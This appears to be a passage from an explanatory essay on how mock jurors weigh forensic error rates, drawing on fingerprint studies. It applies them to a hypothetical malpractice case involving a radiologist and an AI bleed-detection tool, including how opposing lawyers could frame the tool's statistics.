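Experiments on fingerprint evidence can show whether the size of the error rate matters, because they have varied it. In *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022), participants read about a murder case in which an examiner had matched a print from the victim's windowsill to the defendant. In one of the experiments, with 499 people, some read that examiners had been right in 63% of test comparisons and others read 99%, with the right and wrong answers given as counts. The first group rated the likelihood that the print was the defendant's at an average of 64.5 out of 100, and the second group at 89.0. Their average ratings of how likely he was to be the murderer were 59.8 and 72.5.

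The number clearly affected people's beliefs. By contrast, a DNA laboratory's error rate of 0.1% or 2% had no effect on verdicts in a 1995 experiment by Koehler and others. Ribeiro and colleagues, who cite the experiment, suspect that its participants got too little explanation of where the figure came from. Both rates were also low, so the difference between them gave people much less reason to change their minds than the difference between 63% and 99%.

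An accuracy figure matters most when it is worse than people expect, as in the game-show experiment. *The impact of proficiency testing information and error aversions* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2019) found that mock jurors who knew nothing about a fingerprint examiner's test results trusted him about as much as those who knew he had done very well. *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence* (Garrett, Crozier and Grady, 2020) found that error rates reduced guilty votes based on fingerprints but not those based on voice comparison, which people already trusted less.

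Mock jurors also seem to pay little attention to what kind of error a rate describes. In Mitchell and Garrett's study, it made no difference to them whether the examiner had declared false matches or overlooked true ones. The type of error mattered because the examiner in this case had declared a match. If he sometimes overlooks true matches but never declares false ones, his match is very strong evidence. People in the radiology experiment may likewise have treated both error rates as reasons for leniency.

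Admitting that errors happen can affect jurors' judgement even when no error rate is given. *How Jurors Evaluate Fingerprint Evidence* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2013) compared an examiner who called the risk of a false match "infinitesimal" with one who said that examiners sometimes make mistakes and that the print might not be the defendant's. The admission lowered the average rating of how likely the defendant was to be the robber from 5.41 to 4.91 on a seven-point scale. This gives some support to the idea that mentioning mistakes was enough to help the radiologist.

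In a mock robbery trial with 1,716 people, evidence about the particular fingerprint had a larger effect than a general statement about errors. According to a summary by CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, 76% voted to convict after hearing only the prosecution's fingerprint expert. The share was 58% when a defence expert explained the general risk of error, 38% when he said the print was unsuitable for comparison, and 32% when he said it was not the defendant's. A radiologist's lawyer might therefore do better with an expert who testifies that a missed bleed was barely visible than with the AI's false discovery rate.

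### Who chooses the figure

The researchers in the radiology experiment chose which error rate people saw, but in a trial each side's lawyers would look for the figure that helped their client. Both sides would find one for the tool described earlier, in the hospital where 2% of scans show a bleed.

| | The radiologist's lawyer | The patient's lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found the bleed | "Half of its alarms are false" | "It gives a false alarm on only 1% of scans without a bleed" |
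| The AI missed the bleed | "When it clears a scan, it is right 99% of the time" | "It misses about half of all bleeds, so she should not have relied on it" |

All four statements are true. The patient's lawyer could also call the AI 98% accurate, though a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate too. Either lawyer can say that half the alarms are false or that half are real, and the two wordings may affect jurors differently.

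The opposing lawyer can reply with another figure only if she can get it. The developer and the hospital probably hold the test results, and they may have reasons to protect the tool or the radiologist. The jury may not even learn what the AI found. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images, which implies that others do not.

Crime laboratories could also gain convictions by disclosing only their good scores. *Juror Appraisals of Forensic Science Evidence* (Crozier, Kukucka and Garrett, 2020) found that fewer participants voted to convict when an examiner disclosed six mistakes in the past year than when he said nothing about his record. In the second of its two studies, more voted to convict when he disclosed no mistakes than when he said nothing. The summary of the research warns against selective disclosure. Even when the examiner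 disclosed six mistakes, 65% of participants voted to convict in one study and 71% in the other, so an honest disclosure would not have ruined the prosecution's case.

An interested party may also give a figure that is wrong. In 2003, the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit said on television that the probability of error was 0%, according to *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*. Within months, the FBI admitted that its examiners had matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to the wrong man.

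Even researchers acting in good faith can get different error rates from the same results, depending on how they count. *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* (Kukucka, 2022) discusses a study in which handwriting examiners wrongly attributed samples from different people to one writer 114 times. The study reported a false positive rate of 3.1%, with inconclusive answers included in the total. Without them, the rate is 3.6%. This small gap would grow if examiners gave more inconclusive answers.

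A judge could limit selective presentation by requiring the parties to show the jury all four counts: bleeds found, bleeds missed, false alarms and correct clearances. Ribeiro and colleagues' participants responded sensibly to similar counts. But their task was easier because the fingerprint tests contained equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, whereas jurors in a radiology case would have to consider a rare condition.
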